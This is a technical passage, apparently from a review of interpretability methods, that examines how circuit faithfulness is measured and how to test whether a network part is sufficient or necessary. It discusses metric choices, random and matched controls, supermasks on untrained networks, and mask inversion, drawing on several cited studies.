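### Accuracy, exact match, logit difference and KL divergence

Accuracy and exact match depend only on which answer scores highest. The logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus that of a particular wrong answer, depends on two answers, and the KL divergence depends on all of them.

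Suppose only three next words are possible and the probabilities are the same on every prompt. The table compares two cut-down models with the full one.

| | Full model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Mary" (right) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Probability of "John" | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.025 |
| Probability of "the" | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.525 |
| Accuracy, choosing between the names | 100% | 100% | 100% |
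| Exact match with the full model | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Logit difference, "Mary" minus "John" | 2.89 | 0.29 | 2.89 |
| KL divergence from the full model | 0 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Model A keeps perfect accuracy and exact match but loses nine tenths of the logit difference. Model B keeps the logit difference exactly, but its top answer is now "the". Both changes increase the KL divergence by almost the same amount, so we can't tell from it what went wrong. The masks of Ahmad and colleagues likewise had almost the same KL divergence for IOI and Greater-Than, although exact match was far lower for Greater-Than.

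Researchers often call agreement with the full model "faithfulness", but they don't all compute it the same way. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) uses a distance, where lower is better, while Mueller and colleagues use a ratio, where 1 means agreement. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable changes to the measurement method often change the scores significantly.

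### Counting directions by accuracy and by outputs

Mehendale and Chopra show how much the apparent size of a part can depend on how outputs are compared. They trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 97. Such networks often memorise the training examples long before they answer new ones correctly, and this late improvement is called grokking.

One network was an MLP with 128 hidden units, trained to output 1 for the right answer and 0 for the other 96. Mehendale and Chopra truncated its first weight matrix to the k strongest singular directions and left the rest of the network alone. Their accuracy-based count is the smallest k that keeps 99 per cent of the network's test accuracy. Their output-based count is the smallest k for which

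‖fₖ − f‖ ≤ 0.1 ‖f‖

where f lists all the full network's outputs on the test inputs and fₖ lists those of the truncated one. For networks trained to predict probabilities, they use logits with the average subtracted. Model A above would fail this test badly, because its logits differ from the full model's by 90 per cent.

| Training step | Test accuracy | Median margin | Directions needed, by accuracy | Directions needed, by outputs | Effective rank |
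|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 67% | 0.025 | 119 | 122 | 115.8 |
| 20,000 | 100% | 0.470 | 65 | 122 | 114.4 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 0.611 | 89 | 127 | 104.0 |

By step 20,000, the solution had shrunk to about half the matrix when measured by accuracy, but it hadn't shrunk at all when measured by outputs. The margin, which is the right answer's output minus the largest other output, explains the difference. A prediction can't change unless some output moves by at least half the margin. At a margin of 0.025, a shift of 0.0125 can be enough, but at 0.470 the shift must be at least 0.235. More directions could therefore be removed without lowering accuracy, even though the outputs still depended on them.

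The accuracy-based count then rose again, from 65 to 89, although test accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. The 65 strongest directions had grown by about half, while the others stayed nearly the same size. Each hidden unit squares its input, so when a strong contribution t and a weak contribution r are added together, removing r changes the result by 2tr + r². As t grew, removing the same r changed the result more. Keeping only the 65 strongest directions gave 99 per cent accuracy at step 20,000 but 58 per cent at the end. Effective rank would have been misleading here too, because it fell while both counts rose.

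The output-based count is also biased. The target outputs are made up equally of waves of many frequencies, and losing one frequency changes the outputs by about 14 per cent. A 10 per cent limit therefore requires keeping every frequency, which makes the count high. A looser limit would probably lower it. The truncated network also has to reproduce many outputs that belong to wrong answers. The accuracy-based count is the relevant one for judging whether a part can do the sum, while the output-based count is better for judging whether the part computes what the full network computes.

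In a one-layer transformer, keeping the outputs within 10 per cent took 27 to 53 directions, depending on the matrix, three thousand steps before test accuracy reached 95 per cent. By the end of training it took 8 to 13. The accuracy-based counts were also about 8 to 13 by then, so a growing margin can't explain the fall. The embedding matrix uses about four frequencies, each of which needs two directions, and this matches its count of about 8. These results are good evidence of a compact solution, but Mehendale and Chopra truncated one matrix at a time, so the counts don't show that the network would still work with all its matrices cut to this size together.

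### Scores over a range of sizes

A result for one chosen size can flatter a method that happens to do well there. Mueller and colleagues therefore test each method at ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the connections. At each size they compute

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where m is the logit difference between the original prompt's right answer and the corrupted prompt's. N is the full network, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. If m is 3 for the full network, −3 for the empty circuit and 1.5 for the circuit, f is 0.75.

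With k as the share of connections kept, the benchmark has two scores:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is ∫ f dk, the area under the curve of f. Higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD), which some papers call the circuit-model difference, is ∫ |1 − f| dk, the area between the curve and 1. Zero is best.

The CPR is higher for circuits that do the task better, even if they outperform the full network, because f exceeds 1 when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. Mondorf and colleagues list a CPR of 1.89 for the benchmark's best baseline, a form of attribution patching, on IOI in GPT-2 Small, which means that its circuits exaggerate the model's behaviour rather than preserve it.

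The same baseline has a CMD of 0.02. If both scores came from the same circuits, the CMD would be at least the gap between the CPR and 1, which is 0.89 here, so they must come from different circuits. Presumably, for the CPR the method selects connections that help the right answer, and for the CMD it selects connections with any large effect, helpful or harmful.

Both scores also give little information about small circuits. The integral weights every percentage point of size equally, so sizes above 50 per cent get half the weight and sizes below 1 per cent get a hundredth of it. If one method's circuits matched the full model from 1 per cent of the connections upwards, and another's matched it only from 5 per cent, with f equal to zero at smaller sizes in both cases, their CMDs would be about 0.01 and 0.03. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, several methods score 0.02 or 0.03, a range too narrow to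 show which finds the smallest working circuit. The values of f at small sizes would be more informative.

### Behavioural recovery rank

All these counts depend on dividing the network into matrices or components. In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) instead treat all the network's parameters as one vector θ and look for the directions in parameter space that affect the outputs.

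Suppose a model computes (a + b)x, with a = 3 and b = 1 after training. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount doesn't change the output, so only the component of (a, b) along (1, 1)/√2 affects it. For (3, 1), that component is (2, 2), which gives the same output, 4x. One direction is therefore enough to preserve the behaviour, although deleting either weight would change it.

For a real network, the procedure has four steps:

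1. Define a loss that is zero when the outputs on a chosen set of inputs, the probe set, equal those of the trained network θ*, and that grows with the squared difference.
2. Compute the matrix of second derivatives of this loss at θ*, called the behavioural Hessian. Its leading eigenvectors are the directions in which a small change to the parameters alters the outputs most.
3. Rebuild the network from the first k of these directions: θₖ = θref + Πₖ(θ* − θref). The reference point θref is either zero or the network's starting weights, and Πₖ keeps only the components along those k directions.
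4. Find the smallest k for which the rebuilt network performs within a chosen tolerance. This is the behavioural recovery rank.

Matveev and colleagues trained "student" networks of different widths to imitate a "teacher" with 10 hidden neurons. Each extra neuron in the student adds 21 parameters. Each one raised the recovery rank by an average of 10.8 directions up to the teacher's width, but by only 1.7 beyond it. Past that width, the number of parameters that three simple pruning methods had to keep still grew. The extra neurons therefore added little that the task required, but the redundancy was spread across many weights, so pruning couldn't remove it.

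Part of this gap came from pruning without readjustment. When Matveev and colleagues refitted the output layer after each removal, the size that neuron pruning needed also stopped growing with the student's width. This levelling off also depends on the tolerance. At strict tolerances the recovery rank kept rising, and for networks that classify handwritten digits it rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

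Each direction has one entry for every parameter, so a low recovery rank doesn't mean that the network is easy to compress. The same function can also have different recovery ranks. In the student networks, sorting the directions by their estimated contribution to the loss, instead of by sensitivity alone, roughly halved the rank. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights can also change the rank, even though the outputs stay the same.

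### Dependence on the prompts

The probe set limits how many directions this method can find. With 20 inputs and 10 outputs per input, the Hessian has at most 200 directions with measurable effect, however many the network uses on other inputs. A small probe set can therefore make a part look smaller than it is.

The choice of prompts also affects which part a method selects. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly drew two random subsets, each with 20 per cent of a task's examples, found a circuit on each, and compared the two rankings of connections by importance. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the rankings agreed more closely when the dataset was larger and when the model had already mastered the task. Agreement was also higher for MLP layers than for attention. However closely the rankings agree, they don't establish whether a circuit found on one subset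 would work on the other.

MIB tests transfer more directly, using a private IOI test set with names and objects that don't appear in the public data. The attribution patching baseline did about equally well on both, with a CMD of 0.03 on the public test set and 0.02 on the private one. The circuits therefore don't depend on particular names, though changing the names and objects is only a mild change to the prompts.

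A compressed model can lose more performance when the test text differs more from the sample text used to compress it. For example, whitened truncation based on sample text from WikiText-2 damaged LLaMA-7B much more on C4 than on WikiText-2. This is only indirect evidence about a circuit for one behaviour, because the damage was to general language modelling ability.

The corrupted prompts also determine which distinction the circuit has to make. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the corruption replaces a name in an IOI sentence with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name. The ablation used in the search also has a large effect on the score. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it searched with corrupted prompts and 0.29 when it searched with average activations. The benchmark tested both sets of circuits with corrupted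 prompts, so the first search had the advantage of matching the test.

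## Comparison with random subsets and other controls

A small part of a network may preserve a behaviour simply because almost any part of that size would. To check for this, researchers repeat the test on other parts as controls. Each control can rule out a different explanation for a good result.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Random subset of the same size | Any selection of that many weights, heads or directions would do |
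| Random subspace of the same rank | Any k dimensions would do, whether or not they line up with singular directions |
| The weakest k singular directions | The strength of the directions makes no difference |
| Random selection matched for layer and norm | Any change of that size in that place would have the same effect |
| The same mask training on an untrained network | Mask training created the behaviour |

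A random subset of singular directions keeps some of them at full strength and drops the rest. A random subspace has k perpendicular axes that point in random directions, so projecting onto it keeps a piece of every singular direction. In d dimensions, that piece has on average k/d of the direction's squared length. With 13 of 128 dimensions this is 10 per cent, so each direction shrinks to roughly a third of its length. A random subset of 13 would keep on average only 1.3 of the 13 strongest directions, but at their full length.

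### Truncation controls in the grokking networks

Mehendale and Chopra ran several of these controls on their networks for addition modulo 97. For each matrix, they set k to the accuracy-based count, which is the number of directions that keeps 99 per cent of the test accuracy, and kept k directions chosen in other ways. They averaged the results for random choices over 10 draws. The table gives the test accuracy in per cent; guessing would score about 1.

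| Matrix | Directions kept | Strongest | Weakest | Random subset | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, into the MLP block | 13 of 128 | 99.8 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Transformer, embedding | 8 of 97 | 99.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Transformer, final matrix | 9 of 98 | 99.9 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 6.0 |
| Stand-alone MLP, first layer | 89 of 128 | 99.3 | 28.3 | 31.3 | 22.7 |

The strongest directions score highly because of how k was chosen, so the evidence is the controls' low scores. In the transformer, the controls fail almost completely. The weakest directions score 5.5 per cent, about the same as the transformer scores when its MLP block contributes nothing. A random subset scores slightly lower, while a random subspace scores higher, probably because it passes on a weakened version of every strong direction.

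The comparison is less informative for the stand-alone MLP, because the selected part has 89 of the matrix's 128 directions, or about 70 per cent, and so isn't small. A random set of 89 contains about 62 of the 89 strongest on average, so the control includes most of the part it is supposed to differ from. Its score of 31.3 per cent still suggests that the network depends on the 27 or so strongest directions that the control lacks.

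### Six attention heads against 200 random sets

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from particle accelerator collisions. Its task is to separate jets produced by top quarks from those produced by lighter quarks and gluons. Rai and Ganguly switched off each of its 16 attention heads in turn, selected the six whose removal reduced performance most, and tested the network with only those six running.

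The score is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the network rates a random top-quark jet as more top-like than a random background jet. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The full network scored 0.979 and the six heads scored 0.953, or 97.3 per cent of the full score. But 200 random sets of six heads averaged 0.869, or 89 per cent of the full score. The task apparently doesn't depend much on the attention heads, since a linear classifier trained on the particle embeddings, taken before any of the heads, reached 0.918.

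Eight of the 200 random sets did at least as well as the chosen one, which we couldn't have learned from the average. That puts the chosen set at the 96th percentile. There are 8,008 ways to choose six heads out of 16, so about 320 of them would probably do at least as well. Allowing for sampling error, the number could be from about 160 to 620.

Reporting the standard deviation along with the mean doesn't solve the problem. The standard deviation was 0.125, so the chosen set was only 0.67 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores followed a bell curve, a quarter of random sets would beat it, but only 4 per cent did. The scores are far from a bell curve because an AUC can't exceed 1, which is barely one standard deviation above the mean, while some random sets scored below 0.65. Rai and Ganguly reported the percentile for this reason.

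They accept that their six heads aren't the only good set, but argue that the set also has a clear structure, in which early heads supply a signal and later heads relay it and read it out. To support that argument, they would have to analyse the eight successful random sets in the same way. The head with the largest effect scored 0.868 by itself, almost exactly the average for a random set of six. Putting that head into every random set would test whether the choice of the other five matters.

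The number of random draws limits how strong such evidence can be. If b of N random sets do at least as well as the chosen one, a standard estimate of the probability that a random set would do so is (b + 1)/(N + 1). For the jet classifier this is 9/201, or 0.045. The estimate can't fall below 1/11 with 10 draws, or below 1/2 with one.

### Matching the layer and the size of the change

A random selection can also be a poor control because it differs from the chosen part in irrelevant ways. Changing large weights may do more damage than changing small ones, and the damage may also depend on the layer. A control matched for weight size and layer removes these differences.

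Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026) used closely matched controls in *DV-Lens*. Their method estimates which words each column of a weight matrix promotes, accounting for what later layers do to its output. They edited the 0.05 to 5 per cent of columns most relevant to a concept such as a country or a profession. The edits weakened the direction associated with the right answer, strengthened the direction of a wrong answer, or did both. An edit succeeded if the right answer disappeared or, for edits aimed at a particular wrong answer, if that answer appeared.

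Cui and colleagues compared each edit with a control that changed the same number of other columns in the same matrix. These columns had similar norms, and the change was the same size as the original edit but in a random direction. Across 21 models, the chosen edits succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time on average and the controls 3.1 per cent. The size of the edits and the choice of matrix therefore can't explain their success.

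The control used only one random draw for each edit. That would be very weak evidence for a single edit, but the averages cover thousands of edits, so the gap of 28 percentage points is unlikely to be due to luck. One draw per edit isn't enough to measure how much the control's success rate would vary across repeats of the whole comparison.

A more serious problem is that the control randomises both the columns and the direction of the change. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a component of only about 1/64 along any given direction, so the control edits would barely affect the concept even if the random columns were as suitable as the chosen ones. Showing that the choice of columns matters would require applying the direction used in the real edit to random columns. The published comparison supports the choice of columns and direction together, but not the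 claim that these particular columns carry the concept.

A control may also need to match the way the network is parameterised. Mehendale and Chopra tested whether limiting a matrix to low rank makes their MLP generalise sooner. They imposed the limit by writing the matrix as a product AB, where the inner dimension r is the highest possible rank.

| First-layer matrix of the MLP | Step at which test accuracy reaches 95% |
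|---|---|
| Ordinary matrix | 12,483 |
| Product AB, rank limited to 64 | 2,450 |
| Product AB, no limit on rank | 1,667 |

Training a product of two matrices instead of a single matrix speeds up learning, but making that product low rank slows it down. The low-rank product learns five times faster than the ordinary matrix but more slowly than a full-rank product. Without the full-rank product as a matched control, the speed-up would seem to come from low rank.

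### Random units that match the localised ones

Sometimes the control does as well as the chosen part of the network. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) damaged LLaVA 1.6, a language model that also accepts images, and compared its picture-naming mistakes with those of 278 people who had lost some language ability after a stroke. They multiplied the weights of selected units by random noise, where a unit is one of the 5,120 dimensions of a layer's activations. They tried 4,000 combinations of layer, noise strength and share of units affected, and looked for the one that best fitted each patient. A good match meant agreement in at least six of seven response categories.

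The model matched 59.4 per cent of the patients when Yang and colleagues damaged randomly selected units. As a control, they damaged the units whose activations responded most strongly to the naming task, and the model matched 58.3 per cent, a difference well within the variation between random seeds. The share of patients matched in all seven categories was also nearly the same, at 37.4 per cent with random units and 36.7 per cent with the most responsive units.

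So the model's ability to reproduce patients' errors is no evidence that the localised units have a special role in naming, but the result doesn't rule one out either. The search over 4,000 combinations could find a good fit for many patients even if the two kinds of damage had different effects under the same settings. Many combinations also affect most of the layer. When each selection includes 60 per cent of the units, the localised selection and a random one share 60 per cent of their units on average, and at 100 per cent they are identical. The experiment also added noise to the units instead of removing them, so it doesn't show what the model could do without them.

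### Supermasks on untrained networks

Random subsets and matched edits can't rule out the possibility that training the mask created the behaviour. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) showed that a mask can create behaviour. They applied masks to networks whose weights still had their random starting values, and some of the masked networks performed better than chance. They called the masks that did this supermasks.

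One of their networks had 266,000 weights and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Before training, it scored about 10 per cent, the same as guessing, and applying a random mask didn't help. The table compares several better masks on this network and on one with six convolutional layers that classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. CIFAR-10 also has ten classes, so guessing again gives 10 per cent.

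| What is applied to the untrained network | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mask based on a trained copy's weights | 79.3% | 24.0% |
| The same kind of mask, with constants in place of the weights | 86.3% | 41.0% |
| Mask trained by gradient descent | 95.3% | 65.3% |
| Trained mask, with constants and rescaling | 98.0% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary training of the weights, no mask | 97.7% | 78.3% |

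The best-known figure, 86 per cent on MNIST, comes from a simple rule rather than a trained mask. Zhou and colleagues trained a copy of the network and selected the weights that ended up large and kept their original sign. They applied this mask to the untrained network and replaced each remaining weight with a constant of the same sign. The mask therefore contained information from training, although the weights themselves did not.

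The trained masks pose a more direct problem because they need no trained copy of the network. Zhou and colleagues trained them much as Csordás and colleagues trained theirs. The best version also multiplied each layer's weights by the ratio of total weights to kept weights, so keeping half of them doubled their size. On MNIST, this version slightly outperformed ordinary training.

An untrained network can't recognise digits, so the masks must have created the ability. A trained mask's accuracy alone therefore doesn't show what a model was already doing. Testing on new examples doesn't solve the problem, since the supermasks also worked on images they weren't trained on.

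The risk that a mask builds a new computation probably depends on how much freedom the mask has. The trained supermasks kept between 11 and 93 per cent of the weights. The weight masks that perform IOI in GPT-2 Small keep about 2 per cent, which leaves fewer weights to build one from. A mask over that model's 37,020 singular directions also has far fewer entries than a mask over 266,000 weights. But these are different networks doing different tasks, so the comparison can't show that the smaller masks are safe.

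The direct test is to repeat the mask training on an untrained network with the same architecture and size limit. If the loss measures agreement with the full model, the target should still be the trained model's output. Using the untrained network's own output would make the control meaningless, because that network agrees perfectly with itself when nothing is removed.

### The random-model control in practice

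Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) ran such a control in *Break It Down*, which tested whether networks split a task into separate subroutines. In one task, a network saw four images and had to find the one that broke a rule. In the other three images, one shape was both inside another and touching it. A network might check these two conditions separately or learn to recognise only the combination.

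After training the network on the full rule, they trained a mask for each condition. They then measured how much more accurate the resulting subnetwork was on examples that depended on the target condition than on examples that depended on the other. A large difference suggests that the subnetwork handles the target condition and not the other. They also deleted the subnetwork from the full model and measured how much more accurate the remaining network was on the other condition's examples than on the target's.

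Most of the results differed significantly from zero, which on its own would suggest separate subroutines. But Lepori and colleagues repeated the experiments on randomly initialised models. For ResNet50, an image-recognition network, they tested three rules with two conditions each, and three of the six results did not differ significantly from those of a random model. The other three did, as did all the main results for BERT-Small, a small language model.

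This outcome is a good argument for running the control, because a comparison with zero would have counted some results as evidence of learned structure even though a mask on random weights produced much the same pattern. In the three cases that failed, the masks provide no good evidence that ResNet50 contains the subroutines. It could still contain them and give results that a random model can match. The results that passed are more convincing, because mask training alone doesn't reproduce them.

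A network that went through similar training without learning the behaviour can be a stricter control than a random model, because training changes a network in many ways unrelated to a particular behaviour. Mehendale and Chopra had seven such networks, transformers that memorised their training examples but never learned to add new pairs of numbers.

In the successful transformers, the subspace that attention writes to lined up closely with the subspace that the MLP block reads from. The average cosine between them was 0.923, against 0.248 for random subspaces. The two subspaces were just as well aligned in the seven unsuccessful transformers, so the alignment can't explain the difference in ability to add.

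In the same test, the number of directions that the outputs depend on stayed two to nine times higher in the unsuccessful transformers than in the successful ones, so the small count in the successful ones isn't a general effect of training. In the stand-alone MLP, by contrast, the outputs depended on about 122 of 128 directions soon after it had learned to add. The count was 116 in an untrained MLP and 123 in one trained on random answers, so a count of 122 isn't evidence of anything specific to addition.

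### Whether a random subset is a fair opponent

Training adjusts a mask over thousands of steps, while the random control is usually a single draw. In the jet classifier, where 4 per cent of random sets matched the chosen one, 17 random draws would give an even chance of finding a set at least as good. A fairer comparison would test many random sets on the examples used to train the mask, keep the best one, and score that set and the mask on new examples.

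When the part is very small, even testing many random subsets may not help. Suppose a behaviour needs three particular directions and each random subset keeps 5 per cent of all directions. The chance that a subset includes all three is about 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If there were 1,000 separate groups of three, each able to produce the behaviour by itself, still only about 12 per cent of random subsets would contain a complete group. Random subsets can therefore fail most of the time even when many different parts would work. Their failure shows that the choice of directions matters, but not that the learned part is the only good choice or the one the network normally uses.

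A random subset can also fail because it keeps too few directions in the matrices the behaviour depends on. A learned mask might keep most of its directions in a few matrices, while a uniform random selection spreads them over the whole network. Learned masks may also contain fractional values. Shuffling the mask's values among the directions of each matrix controls for both differences, because it keeps the amount retained in each matrix the same and changes only which directions receive which values.

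A simple but sensible method is often harder to beat than a random one. Cui and colleagues also grouped weight columns by the words they promote, and used the groups to calculate a score for each of 48 language models. The score's rank correlation with the models' benchmark performance was 0.904. When they shuffled the group labels, the correlation averaged 0.216 and never reached 0.904 in 128 shuffles. Grouping the columns by their raw weights instead gave a correlation of 0.800, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference from 0.904 included zero. The method clearly beats random grouping, but the evidence that it beats the simpler grouping is weak.

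To measure what training adds, the best control is often an untrained version of the method, like the untrained projectors that Bini and colleagues used for compression. To test whether training created the behaviour, the control has to apply the same training to a network that lacks the behaviour.

Ahmad and colleagues give KL divergences for their learned masks over singular directions in GPT-2 Small, but none for the strongest directions or random ones, so the size of the advantage they claim over these two baselines is unclear.

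The claim is plausible, particularly for random directions. A random mask that removes more than 90 per cent of the directions would give most OV and MLP directions the corrupted input and push the model strongly towards the wrong answer, so almost any mask trained to prevent this should do better. A comparison with the strongest directions would be more informative if it kept as many in each matrix as the learned mask does, because it would then test which directions were chosen separately from how many were kept in each matrix. Neither baseline would show whether the same training could find an equally good mask in an untrained GPT-2.

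## Removing the part or inverting the mask

A part that beats every random subset may still be unnecessary. To find out, an experimenter removes only that part from the network. If performance drops, the part is necessary, but perhaps for everything the network does and not just for the behaviour in question, so the full test also includes control tasks.

### Four measurements

Running each version of the network on both kinds of task gives four measurements. This pattern would best support the claim that a part carries one behaviour:

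| | Target task | Control tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Only the part runs | Works, so the part is sufficient | Fail |
| Only the part is missing | Fails, so the part is necessary | Work, so the damage is specific |

Other patterns support different claims.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The target task works with only the part and also without it | The part is sufficient, but the network has a backup |
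| The target task fails in both cases | The network needs the part, but the part relies on something outside it |
| The target task fails with only the part and works without it | The part is neither sufficient nor necessary |
| Every task fails without the part | All the tasks use the part, or the method of removal disrupts the whole network |

Control tasks are most useful when the part is removed and the rest of the network is left intact. When a small part runs alone, other tasks nearly always fail because most of what they rely on is gone.

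Without control tasks, removal results are hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues took their DiscoGP circuit for IOI and removed its attention heads from one layer at a time. In most layers this lowered accuracy more than removing the heads chosen by ACDC, and the gap was largest in the early layers. But every later layer builds on the early ones, so losing early heads could also damage unrelated abilities. DiscoGP's circuit also has more heads in those layers than ACDC's, so they removed more heads when testing DiscoGP.

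### Inverting the mask

The easiest way to remove the part found by a learned mask is to swap the mask's zeros and ones and run the network with the inverted mask. Csordás and colleagues did this with networks trained to add two pairs of numbers modulo 100, with separate input and output units for each pair. One was a feedforward network, which received one pair at a time. The other was an LSTM, a recurrent network that updates a memory over several steps, and it received both pairs together. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Guessing would score about 1.

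| Mask | Feedforward, pair 1 | Feedforward, pair 2 | LSTM, pair 1 | LSTM, pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Pair 1, inverted | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |
| Pair 2 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Pair 2, inverted | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 |

This is close to the ideal pattern. The networks seem to have learned addition twice, once for each pair, instead of reusing the same weights. The separation is cleaner in the LSTM than in the feedforward network, which still scored 20 per cent on pair 1 after losing its pair 1 weights. That score is well above chance, though it varied a lot between runs.

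Csordás and colleagues also checked that their masks could detect shared weights. They copied one pair's input and output weights to the other pair, so that the hidden layers had no information about which pair was in use. The two masks then overlapped almost completely in the hidden layers.

Mask inversion gives a clear result only when the tasks use separate weights. In the earlier network that either adds or multiplies, both operations use the same input and output units, and their masks share many weights at those units. Inverting either mask therefore removes weights that the other operation also uses.

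| Mask | Feedforward, addition | Feedforward, multiplication | LSTM, addition | LSTM, multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, inverted | 13 | 69 | 2 | 6 |
| Multiplication, inverted | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |

Removing the multiplication weights damaged addition more than removing the addition weights damaged multiplication, probably because the multiplication mask is much larger. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the two operations are only partly separate. The result doesn't show whether the operations share any of the arithmetic itself or just the layers that read the digits and write the answer.

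### A backup in the hidden layers

The double-addition result may have a trivial explanation. The mask for pair 1 includes the connections that bring in the pair 1 numbers and send out their sum. Inverting it cuts those connections, so the network might fail on pair 1 even if its hidden layers could still add.

Csordás and colleagues therefore inverted the mask in the hidden layers only. In one version, the input and output layers used a mask trained on both sums, which kept the connections that either sum needed. Performance on pair 1 was still only 7 per cent in the feedforward network and 16 per cent in the LSTM, compared with 62 and 97 per cent on pair 2. Losing input and output connections therefore can't fully explain the poor performance on pair 1.

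In another version, with the input and output layers left completely unmasked, the networks scored around 90 per cent on both pairs, including the pair whose hidden weights were missing. So the hidden weights selected for pair 1 are sufficient, given the right input and output layers, but not necessary, because the rest of the hidden layers can also compute the sum.

The backup apparently relies on input and output weights that the mask for both sums leaves out. This makes sense, because mask training doesn't favour keeping connections to a backup once the selected hidden weights are sufficient. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the network contains an ensemble of subnetworks that can each solve the problem, but say the cause of this behaviour remains unclear.

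A part can therefore look necessary only because the experimenter had already pruned the rest of the network. Necessity, as defined at the start, requires the rest to be intact. Only the version with unmasked input and output layers tests the hidden weights this way, and its results show that they aren't necessary.

### Weights that only one class needs

Csordás and colleagues also looked for weights that an image classifier uses for a single class. They used the CIFAR-10 photographs and proceeded in three steps:

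1. Train a control mask on all ten classes.
2. Train another mask with one class, such as airplanes, left out of the training images. Weights that only airplanes need should then disappear. The mask for the output layer stays the same as in the control, so the network can still give "airplane" as an answer.
3. Compare the two masked networks on images of all ten classes.

Removing the weights specific to one class from a small convolutional network reduced performance on that class by 40 to 60 per cent, with little loss on the other classes. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network, the drop was almost 100 per cent. Without its airplane weights, the network tended to label airplanes as birds or ships, whose images often have a similar blue background. Removing the cat weights improved performance on dogs, and removing the dog weights improved performance on cats.

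These results are good evidence that the classifiers have class-specific weights, but they probably overstate how much the full networks depend on those weights. The comparison starts from the control mask, which may already have removed backups, as the mask for both sums did in the addition experiment. Also, when the training images contain no airplanes, "airplane" is always a wrong answer, so training favours deletions that lower its score, even if the deleted weights do other things as well. Some of the drop may therefore come from training the mask to suppress the class.

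The same method can leave out combinations of words instead of a class. SCAN is a set of written commands, such as "jump twice", that a network translates into sequences of moves. Csordás and colleagues trained a network on commands of every kind, then trained a mask on data where "jump" appeared only by itself. The masked network did much worse on commands that combined "jump" with other words. In an LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for the jump move. Csordás and colleagues take this as evidence that the network hadn't learned one general rule for combining words. But this time they didn't protect the output layer from masking, so the mask may partly reflect how rare the jump move was in the mask's training data.

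### Removing circuits from weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse transformers, whose circuits are so small that necessity should be easier to test. They fixed the nodes of each circuit at their average activations and left the rest of the network intact, which severely increased the loss on the circuit's task. Removing a larger circuit made the remaining network only slightly worse than removing a small one did, so the small circuits already contain most of what the network needs for the task.

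This test measures the loss on the circuit's own task, which doesn't show whether the damage was limited to that task. It may not have been, because removing a node cuts all its edges, including those outside the circuit. The four main components of the circuit that closes quotation marks have 41 edges, of which the circuit uses only nine. A circuit that counts nested brackets has just four edges of its own, but its components have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Some of those probably serve other behaviours.

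Gao and colleagues also have evidence for the bracket circuit that doesn't depend on removing anything. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the preceding text, and a high average indicates that the model is inside a nested list. If the full model works this way, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, and extra opening brackets in a comment before the list should make it close too many.

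The full model made both mistakes, so the circuit predicts how the intact network fails. A backup that worked by a different method would be unlikely to make the same mistakes. I think this test is the harder of the two to pass by accident, because the pruning procedure used no such prompts.

### The minimal viable subspace

In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) ran all four measurements on two larger language models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B. Earlier work had found a network in the human brain that specialises in formal reasoning, and Kean and Boix-Adsera wanted to know whether language models have something similar.

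The target task is to judge whether a short argument is valid. Given "if the lamp is heavy, it is green", it is valid to conclude that a heavy lamp is green, or that a lamp that isn't green isn't heavy. It is invalid to conclude that a green lamp is heavy, or that a lamp that isn't heavy isn't green. The dataset has 10,720 such arguments in 14 styles of wording, and half of them are valid. The model has to answer 1 for valid or 2 for invalid, without writing out its reasoning first.

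The method looks for the smallest subspace of the residual stream, at one layer, that preserves the answers. Let h be a token's activation at that layer, μ the average activation there over neutral text, and U a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular unit vectors. To keep only the subspace, the program replaces h at every token with

μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

and to remove only the subspace, it uses

μ + (I − UUᵀ)(h − μ)

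Both versions preserve the average and change only the activation's difference from it. For example, let μ = (1, 1) be the average, h = (6, 1) the activation and U = (0.6, 0.8) the direction that spans the subspace. The activation differs from the average by (5, 0), and the part of this difference along U is (1.8, 2.4). Keeping only the subspace gives μ + (1.8, 2.4) = (2.8, 3.4), and removing it gives h − (1.8, 2.4) = (4.2, −1.4).

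Training adjusts U to minimise the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at the end of the prompt, with the weights frozen. QR decomposition keeps the columns of U perpendicular, as in LSP. Kean and Boix-Adsera repeat this for several ranks at 15 layers of each model, and call the smallest subspace that works the minimal viable subspace. Since training can miss a smaller solution, the rank they find is an upper limit on the true minimum.

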